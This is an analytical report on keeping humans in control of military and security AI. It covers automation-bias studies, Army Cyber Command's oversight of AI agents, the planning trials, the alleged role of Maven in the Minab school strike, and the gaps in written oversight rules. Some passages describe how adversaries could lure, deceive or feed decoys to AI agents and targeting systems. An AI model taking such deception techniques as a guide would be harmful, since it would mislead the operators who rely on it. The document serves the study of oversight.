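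In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores. Cadets also relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested, roughly as its designers would want, switching almost twice as often. The public largely ignored that information.

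Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite good reason to accept it. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of these rounds and the public in 45.1%. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so these figures would mean that people almost never accepted correct advice. The figures probably include many participants who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The study is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

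Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment cannot establish this. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI mistakes familiar to many people. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against the public's 52%, although the difference in automation bias remained after adjustment for this. The design tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they notice something when the system raises no alert, as an analyst must when software misses a campaign.

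Research with working analysts has mostly asked them about their work without measuring their accuracy. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) consulted people involved in British national security for a report on human-machine teaming. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, CETaS found that machine learning could help analysts sort and prioritise large amounts of data, but that much depends on the analyst's expertise. CETaS also advised anyone introducing these tools to understand analysts' working conditions, because these affect how analysts treat a model's output. Trust in a model therefore depends partly on who uses it and where, so a high accuracy score in a laboratory is not enough to establish it.

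The foreword to a later report from the centre, CETaS (2024), points out that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI systems as well as to traditional sources. Analysts already have to ask where a report came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. They could do the same with a model's output if the screen showed them evidence, but not if it showed only a verdict. The DeepMind results support showing evidence for fact-checking, at least among people new to the task.

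Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong interviewed six experienced analysts in detail for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*. They describe the work as unpredictable and dependent on expertise, and argue that designers must avoid interfering with how analysts acquire that expertise. Software that handles every routine case could interfere by depriving junior staff of practice. The DeepMind volunteers became more accurate over several rounds of fact-checking, which suggests that practice helps. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, had experts evaluate AI methods that help analysts weigh competing explanations of incomplete or conflicting information. Such a tool could show analysts an innocent explanation that a verdict alone would hide.

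Lay volunteers are a reasonable stand-in for analysts in tests of whether a screen encourages people to copy the AI. The effect appeared in several experiments with different models and tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. But volunteers are a poor guide to how many mistakes an analyst would catch. A specialist on Moldovan politics may know at once that a claim is false, just as people who could recognise birds knew when to ignore the AI. The volunteers also had no commander waiting for an answer and no queue of alerts that might tempt them to approve the AI's answers without checking them, so analysts could catch either more or fewer mistakes than volunteers did.

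A trial like the one Cipher still needs, with some analysts using the software and others working without it, could settle this if it counted both the mistakes analysts caught and the correct answers they overturned. It should also include false evidence planted to deceive the system, because an analyst who catches a model's accidental mistakes may still miss those an adversary designed.

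## Human approval under time pressure in US cyber defence, planning and targeting

In these experiments nobody gained from a participant's hesitation, but in a war an opponent may. Some American officers and commentators argue that a defender who waits for a person to approve every step will lose to an attacker whose software acts alone. US forces now use AI to defend networks, plan operations and prepare target lists. This work differs from defence against information operations, but its public record of people approving machine output under pressure is fuller, and includes approvals given before a strike that destroyed a school.

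### The argument from speed

The Cipher Brief's 2026 opinion article *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* applies the argument to cyber defence, where it is strongest. Military planners describe decision-making as a cycle of observing the situation, working out what it means, deciding and acting. AI can cut the time needed for the first two steps to almost nothing. But if a person makes the decision, the cycle cannot finish until that person decides, and an opponent who lets software handle all four steps can complete many cycles in the meantime.

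The main evidence comes from the Zero Day Clock, which cybersecurity researchers maintain. It tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. It is projected to be less than an hour by the end of 2026. Software can now propose a patch for a flaw it has just found, but if the reviewer doesn't read the proposal until the next morning, attackers have had all night to exploit the flaw.

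Cyber defence also suits the argument because mistakes there often do little harm. The defender owns the network, can test a patch on a copy of it, and can usually undo the patch if it causes trouble. The article calls for rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions, and its author still wants people to make most decisions in planning and intelligence analysis.

The author also argues that a reviewer who cannot check the work adds delay without adding safety. In one example, which does not involve AI, Microsoft employed American "digital escorts" to enter changes that engineers in China had written for US government systems. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often approved changes they did not understand. The author proposes slowing the system or narrowing its task until a person can properly review it, or else admitting that the software decides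 and designing the controls accordingly.

Some reviews may still be fast enough, because the figures record the time to the first attack anywhere in the world, and most networks will have longer than that. A hasty patch can also take down a network.

Attackers can also manipulate automatic defences. At an Army exercise in April 2026, participants explored how to lure and deceive an adversary's AI agents, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). An adversary could do the same to American agents, for example by faking signs of an intrusion so that the software disconnects a server the Army needs. Decoys could trick NATO's proposed warning system in a similar way.

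The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an exercise set in an Indo-Pacific crisis in which AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. The organisers assumed that speed, so the exercise could not test whether it was realistic. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, raised the possibility that the Army would accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime (Breaking Defense).

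### How Army Cyber Command adjusts oversight

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of US Army Cyber Command, described the command's current practice at a conference in Washington in October 2026. All work is "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" for now, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Each AI agent has the same work role as a human, and the AI teams check in with the human team every day. Staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

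Eubank expects the agents to gain independence. In April he said that the Army would fall behind if it used AI only to augment people. In August he told reporters that his staff set the agents' limits daily and that humans still carried all the risk, because the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf" (DefenseScoop). Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command, the joint organisation for all the services, is testing several levels of oversight but has ruled out fully autonomous deployment.

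A daily check-in would not by itself put a person in the loop in the strict sense, because an agent can complete many steps in a day. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. A reviewer who worked twenty times as fast as that officer would still need about six days to check the result, three times as long as the agent took. People can therefore examine only a sample of such work, or judge whether the agent is reliable enough to go unchecked.

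The board makes the second kind of judgement, and it needs a lot of evidence to do so safely. If staff watch an agent complete 300 tasks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a mistake. If the agent then does 10,000 tasks a day alone, it could make 100 mistakes a day. The calculation also assumes that later tasks resemble the ones staff watched, and an enemy will try to make them different.

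Even so, the arrangement has an advantage over a fixed rule requiring human approval for everything. The board can let an agent sort log files on its own while keeping a person in charge of disconnecting servers, and it can withdraw permission when an agent makes mistakes. This advantage depends largely on whether the board withdraws permission even when the command is busy, which is when independent agents save the most time.

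### Fast rumours and slow attribution

The argument from speed applies to only part of the defence against information operations. A false recording can reach voters within minutes, and on the eve of an election a correction the next day may come too late. But AI can speed up only the writing and posting of a rumour, and people still have to read it, believe it and pass it on. After the Bondi Junction stabbings, about four hours passed between the first post that named an innocent student and the sharp rise in mentions, which gave an operator time to act.

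Attribution takes far longer, and the defender seldom loses much by waiting. VIGINUM detected Rokh Solis in March 2026 and published its findings in June. A government would gain nothing by accusing a foreign state within seconds instead of waiting a week for better evidence.

Mistakes are also harder to recognise and undo in defence against information operations than in cyber defence. A technician can test whether a patch closes a flaw, but no test shows within minutes whether 300 accounts belong to a campaign or to worried residents. If a platform restores a citizen's post only after an election, the people who would have read it before the vote have missed it. A government that acts against posts is also interfering with other people's speech, whereas an army defending its network is acting on its own property.

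The speed argument therefore supports automating detection, evidence preservation and perhaps a short pause in the spread of a suspicious post, but not removals, sanctions or public accusations.

### The planning trials at Nellis

In 2025 the US Air Force compared the performance of people and software on planning tasks in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A unit from Nellis Air Force Base hosted the trials at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. In DASH 2, participants chose the best available weapon for a target. In DASH 3, which also included Canadian and British operators, the task was to produce a course of action, a sequence of steps that fulfils a commander's intent. For example, a plan for a bomber might cover its route, refuelling and protection from air defences.

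The DASH 3 results come from Henley's Air Force release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The DASH 2 results come from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and from Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

| | DASH 2: choose a weapon | DASH 3: plan a course of action |
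|---|---|---|
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time, people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Quality, software | On par with people | 97% viable and tactically valid (best tool) |
| Quality, people | On par with software | 48% viable and tactically valid |

Few flaws in the method could explain away the difference in speed, but the difference in quality is less certain. The 97% score came from the best of seven teams' tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company behind it had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives beforehand. The human planners had to absorb the same mass of new information and often forgot parts of it. *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that the organisers also deliberately gave them tasks outside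 their specialities. Specialists working in their own field would probably have scored higher than 48%.

The trials also left out much of what makes planning difficult. Claude said that some of the DASH 2 plans would not have worked, such as one in which the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. DASH 3 did not fully include weather either, because the simulation could not handle it, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The best tool's 97% therefore came from a test that largely lacked weather, which had caused problems for earlier software. One operator called some of the plans "80% solutions", good enough to build on but not to use as they were.

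An article in War on the Rocks explains viability narrowly, as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. A plan can be viable in this sense and still direct a missile at the wrong building if the planner's description of the building is wrong.

The releases also do not establish how well people reviewed the software's plans, which is what human approval would require them to do. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to read one company's output. In practice, a commander would see the few solutions the software ranked highest and would have little chance of noticing a better one further down the list.

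Staff could also use the time that software saves to check plans. If a plan takes one minute instead of 19, a staff with the same deadline has 18 more minutes to question the plan's assumptions. The commander could instead shorten the deadline and order more strikes.

### Agent Network and the choice of targets

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to the War on the Rocks article, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds. It leaves target selection to human judgement.

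This leaves the gravest decision to a person, but only after software has narrowed the choice. The commander has freedom of choice, in the NATO researchers' sense, only with enough time to reject all the options or ask for one not on the screen, such as waiting a day for a new satellite image. An adversary could also plant decoy formations and false signals in the data, which the system would turn into well-presented options.

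The article warns that officers may trust polished output that they did not produce and cannot easily check. It proposes cutting the staff who produce information and keeping those with the experience to challenge it. This is sensible in the short term, but it could deprive junior officers of practice.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports and AI that controls the "kill chain", the series of steps from identifying a target to striking it. This distinction is clear on an organisation chart but harder to apply when people take the final step based on earlier steps they had no time to examine.

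### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data sources to help commanders choose targets and coordinate operations. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that, with Maven, 20 people in an Army corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used Maven in the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

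On the first day, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts range from just over 150 to at least 168. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but strong evidence suggests it carried out the strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess. US military investigators also concluded that American forces were probably responsible.

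Public evidence also shows that the site was recognisable as a school. It had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the compound years before the war, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had its own website.

How the school came to be on the target list is much less certain. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March and had not released its findings by 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. The most detailed account comes from unnamed officials who took part in the investigation and spoke to Bloomberg, whose article the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the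 U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Their claims are plausible and specific but remain allegations.

According to these officials, the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although the officials could not explain why.

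The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that assess the risk to civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site. These reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have saved the school.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. The officials may have used a different image, or looked at one that showed the playground without recognising it, but only the investigation's records could establish which.

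Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

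The available evidence therefore does not establish that an AI model chose the school. In the alleged sequence, fast software passed on an old database entry and people believed that something else had checked it, which would not require any error by a model. Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, citing public reports of an AI failure. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material they released does not independently establish such a failure.

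In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and accused Iran of war crimes.

### What Congress heard in September

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI, with witnesses from research institutes and human rights groups (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person who presses it often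 lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software. It also reports a warning from Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA that a faster kill chain makes it difficult to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement before a strike.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against blaming AI for everything. He said commanders decide how much civilian harm they will accept, and the software works within that decision. He added that AI can verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which the people who approved the Minab strike apparently needed. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked for special training for staff who work with targeting systems.

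The witnesses had not seen the Pentagon's findings either, so their testimony is better evidence about how weak approvals generally are than about what happened in Minab. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the hearing was mostly about software that recommends targets to people.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

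1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of one about every 86 seconds. This figure indicates the campaign's pace but does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

Staff did much of the work before the first missile launch. The military had identified the Minab site years earlier, and staff finalised the target list in the last days of February. Many people worked at once, and each target passed through several stages, which could involve analysts, lawyers and commanders. The invented figures below show how much these assumptions matter.

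| Assumption | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One team works for 24 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| Twenty teams work in parallel for 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| Twenty teams work 12 hours a day for five days | 72 minutes |

An average can also hide large differences between targets. Senior people would have spent a long time on a strike on Iran's supreme leader, while a supposed naval building might have been approved as one line in a long list. War Room (2026), a journal of the US Army War College, predicts that people who become a bottleneck in fast systems will cope by bundling decisions. If an officer approves 50 targets together after an hour's meeting, the record may show an hour of review even though nobody discussed the fortieth target.

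An investigator therefore cannot assess time pressure from the number of strikes, and would need to know how long each person had the Minab file open, what it contained and how many other files were waiting. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review what the software assembles, but he was describing such systems in general.

Extra time would have helped only if people had used it to look outside the file. An officer could have spent an hour on a file that described a Revolutionary Guard facility, with old images attached, and still approved the strike in good faith. Looking at a recent image for one minute might have led a colleague to stop it. If the officials' account is right, the officers lacked situation understanding above all. They also misunderstood the system. They thought that Maven checked for outdated intelligence, so they had less reason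 to look for themselves.

Records of influence campaigns can go out of date in the same way. An account that an analyst labelled as part of a Russian network in 2022 may now belong to an ordinary user, and a website that once copied propaganda may have a new owner. Even after careful thought, an operator who sees only the old label may approve a referral that silences the wrong person.

### Limits set in advance

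If nobody has time to judge each action, people can decide beforehand what the software may do and when it must stop. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classes this as control, which people can set in advance or exercise in real time, and distinguishes control from oversight. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, uses the term "steering" for shaping an AI agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts. Setting limits in advance answers the argument that human approval is too slow, because software can apply a limit as fast as it acts.

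A limit that barred Maven from recommending schools as targets would not have saved the school in Minab, because the database did not list it as a school. That error is a reason to doubt a panellist quoted in Axios' article on Cyber Command, who said that people who train a model to hack a whole country "know going in about hospitals, schools and so on".

A better rule would be based on the quality of the evidence. For example, the software could block any strike if the latest image of the site is more than 30 days old, or if any intelligence system contains an unresolved note about a change of use. Either condition would probably have stopped the Minab strike, at least until somebody looked again, though the second would have required the military to connect its databases. Software can check 1,000 files for old images in minutes. If 200 failed, the twenty teams in the example above could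 spend 24 hours on those alone, with 144 minutes for each instead of 29.

Such rules have drawbacks. A mobile missile launcher may leave before a new image arrives, and even a recent image can mislead whoever reads it. A commander under orders to hit 1,000 targets in a day would also want to waive the rule for the 200 that failed it. The reviews by civilian-harm teams show that a safeguard may not be followed if it is customary but not compulsory. A limit is more likely to hold if only someone outside the operation can waive it and that person's name is recorded each time.

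A defender against information operations could combine a narrow permission with an abort rule. In the earlier example of the false clip about the capital's water supply, three days before an election, the ministry might have an agreement with a platform that lets software slow the spread of up to 200 posts an hour, each for no more than an hour, but not remove any. Every hour an analyst would read 20 of the slowed posts, chosen at random, and stop the software if three or more came from ordinary residents. At two minutes a post, the check would take 40 minutes.

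If 5% of the slowed posts come from residents, the rule stops the software by mistake about one hour in fifteen. If the share rises to 30%, because residents are posting about a real water failure or an attacker has planted decoys, the rule stops the software within the hour about 97% of the time. By then 60 residents have had a post slowed for up to an hour, which is a real but limited harm. The analyst has kept control without approving any post in advance.

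The abort rule depends on the analyst's ability to recognise an ordinary resident, so the problem of situation understanding remains. But the rule does give the analyst a manageable number of posts and the power to act on what they contain. Officials set the thresholds before the crisis, and a government that dislikes a story could set them badly, so somebody other than the ministry should approve them.

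Pressure to loosen limits will be greatest in the emergencies officials wrote them for. Pugh's remark about a different appetite for risk in wartime is reasonable for network defence, where more risk mostly means more mistakes on the Army's own computers. In an election, the equivalent would be letting software slow more posts, for longer and on weaker evidence, when citizens most need to speak. As a precaution, officials could write the emergency settings in peacetime, with an expiry date, so that nobody has to devise them during an emergency.

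Responsibility for the outcome also shifts to the people who wrote the rule and approved the system. If an operator can only watch a rule take effect, an inquiry should look first at those people, as the author in The Cipher Brief argues. An inquiry that questioned only the last officer to approve the Minab strike would miss whoever left the databases unconnected and whoever decided that civilian-harm staff did not have to take part.

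These limits will improve only if somebody compares the results with what the software and its operators expected. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Feldstein asked at the hearing how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Its capacity to do so has shrunk. In May its inspector general found that it had lost or reassigned civilian-harm staff and stopped funding a platform for the data, and that a senior committee on the subject no longer met.

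## Written rules on operator control and what they cover

The civilian-harm reviews that might have caught the mistake in Minab were routine but not compulsory. A written rule can make such reviews compulsory if it covers the system being used. The most detailed rules on operator control concern weapons or civilian uses of AI such as recruitment and border control. These rules may therefore not cover defence against information operations.

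Suppose a ministry buys software that scans public posts, groups accounts that seem to belong to a foreign campaign, and recommends which accounts a platform should remove. An official approves or rejects each recommendation, and the platform makes the final decision. A citizen could lose their account because of a mistake and never learn that the government was involved.

### The current state of the texts

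The most detailed defence rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They use "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. The ministry committed to reviewing them at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but it does not appear to have published a newer version by early December.

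The main American text is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

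In January 2026 the Pentagon also adopted a policy that AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Armed forces have good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off software during an operation. But nobody in the chain of command could waive a supplier's restrictions, and without them the remaining limits are the law and the government's own rules.

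NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, are much shorter. The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. This requirement was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to 16 months for the uses that the Act lists.

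In Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on 21 November 2026 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but the decision gives states no new duties.

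### Which texts cover the takedown tool

JSP 936 covers such software most clearly, if the buyer is the Ministry of Defence. It applies to weapons, decision-support software and even language models for human resources work. It excludes search engines, predictive text and office tools whose output carries little risk. But it does not bind other departments, and the British team that refers posts to platforms belongs to the technology department. The same software would therefore be subject to detailed AI rules in the Ministry of Defence but not in the technology department.

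Directive 3000.09 excludes "cyberspace capabilities" and any system that is not a weapon, so it would not apply to the tool, whichever department used it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That change could bring more targeting software under the directive, but not a tool whose output is a message to a social media company. The Geneva instrument would not cover the tool either, since its subject is weapons that select and attack targets.

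NSPM-11 applies more widely. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and forbids them to use AI "to censor free speech". It defines 11 terms, but not censorship. Officials who regard any request to a platform as censorship could ban the tool outright. Others could reply that a request is not censorship because the platform decides. The ban still addresses a problem that careful reviewers cannot correct, as the British monitoring reports showed, because it governs what the software is used for as well as how accurate its output is.

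The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive is less prominent but comes closer to the example. The department, whose agencies include CISA, revised it in 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive covers the department's intelligence work and requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights and privacy. A referral is not binding, but losing an account could well be a significant effect. The directive also forbids staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches, civil penalties and refusals of benefits, but that list does not include requests to remove posts or accounts.

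The AI Act has two gaps. It does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. A ministry that used the tool only against hostile states could rely on this exclusion. If the ministry also used it against commercial fraud, the Act would apply, but Article 14 probably still would not, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain tools for police, border control and the courts, but not software that recommends accounts for removal. The list does include AI intended to influence how people vote. A defender would answer that the tool is meant to stop such influence, although removing accounts during an election campaign could also affect the vote.

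| Text | Tool in a defence ministry | Tool in a civilian ministry |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 (UK) | Covered | Not covered |
| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Not covered, because it is not a weapon | Not covered |
| NSPM-11 (US) | Covered, mainly by the ban on censorship | Covered if the agency has a national security role |
| Homeland Security directive (US) | Not covered | Covered within that department |
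| NATO principles | Covered in general terms | Not covered |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Not covered if the use is exclusively military | Probably not covered |
| Geneva instrument | Not covered | Not covered |

The expected gap in written rules therefore exists, but it is widest for civilian ministries, which do much of this work. Data protection and human rights law still apply to them, but neither describes what the official using the system must be able to do. A government can also write rules for a single service, as France did with its decrees on VIGINUM.

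### What the official must be able to do

The weapons directive sets the most concrete requirements for the design of the operator's screen. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. One way to make the interface understandable is to show which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or request further input from the operator.

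These duties would suit the takedown tool well. The official would see that the feed from one platform had failed that morning, would know whether the software had already sent a request, and could stop the software. If the software found accounts outside the country or period the ministry had chosen, it would need approval before going further.

The directive's general standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is much looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it allows senior officials to approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, however, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

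Under Article 14, which is more detailed, a person overseeing software must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit also had two people review each referral, with poor results, but the second reviewer saw the first one's recommendation. Having the reviewers judge separately would be a better safeguard.

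JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory duties and "should" for recommendations. The ministry must identify everyone whom the tool affects, analyse which tasks belong to people and which to the machine, and ensure that people remain in control of the effects. It should identify other sources of information when software gives "advice" to an operator, and have an expert check the output behind risky decisions. Meeting only the compulsory duties would produce a well-documented tool, but the official using it might still see only the software's own evidence.

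JSP 936 also accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision, and relies on tests of overall performance instead. This is reasonable for software that recognises vehicles, if it is accurate enough, but less reasonable for takedowns, because knowing that a tool is right 95% of the time does not enable an official to judge whether a particular citizen belongs to a Russian network.

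The American memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A ministry could meet that definition by noticing a month after an election that 150 removed accounts belonged to residents and asking the platform to restore them. NATO's principle of governability is similarly general. It requires appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but does not specify who must be able to deactivate it or how quickly.

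### Who answers for a wrongful takedown

JSP 936 distributes responsibility most carefully. The behaviour of an AI system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator", and the ministry must name the people responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. It must also state who is ultimately accountable in each context of use. Who approves a system depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. Critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers, while minor ones can be approved within the organisation that runs the system. "Novel and contentious" uses merit special attention. A tool that recommends silencing citizens would probably qualify, so someone senior might have to approve it before the official saw any recommendations.

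Directive 3000.09 also requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three to approve them again before fielding. NSPM-11 holds commanders and the heads of agencies accountable for respecting free speech and privacy. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must build in the means of oversight, and the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. NATO's principles require clear human responsibility but let each country decide who is responsible.

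These provisions determine who is accountable to the government, but they would help a citizen who lost an account much less. NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. JSP 936 requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect people's well-being, but the public version omits the internal policy that contains the procedure.

### How anyone checks compliance

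Most checks take place inside the organisation that uses the AI. Each main part of the British ministry must send the ministry's second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. Each has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. But *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of an AI ethics tool developed with the ministry's scientists, states that the guidance for rating ethical risk is not public. An outsider could not check whether the takedown tool had received the right rating, or any rating. The ministry says JSP 936 is in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development.

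American practice is even harder to assess. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies Directive 3000.09. At Homeland Security, the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the AI directive, including its bans, if the exception is lawful and consistent with government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons. A waiver may be sensible in an emergency, but this power lets the person who applies the rules also suspend them.

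A NATO review board was working on a certification standard for responsible AI when the British ministry published JSP 936. Certification could give allies a common test, though it would not by itself give the public access to the results. Of these texts, only the AI Act lets outside regulators demand documents and order corrections, but it excludes the armed forces and national security.

### Control from purchase to review

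An official's control over the tool depends on decisions that other people made months earlier. Boardman and McNeish therefore treat human control as something that organisations must build and maintain throughout a system's life. The table applies their approach to the takedown tool.

| Stage | Who exercises control | Decision about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buyers | How much time and information the contract must guarantee for each decision |
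| Design | Developers and future users | Whether the official can remove accounts from a group or only accept or reject all of it |
| Testing | Testers | Whether trained officials catch planted mistakes and decoys |
| Training | Trainers and managers | Which misleading cases officials practise on |
| Use | Officials and their superiors | Which requests to send, and when to stop using the tool |
| Review | Managers and auditors | Which removals were wrong, and what has to change |

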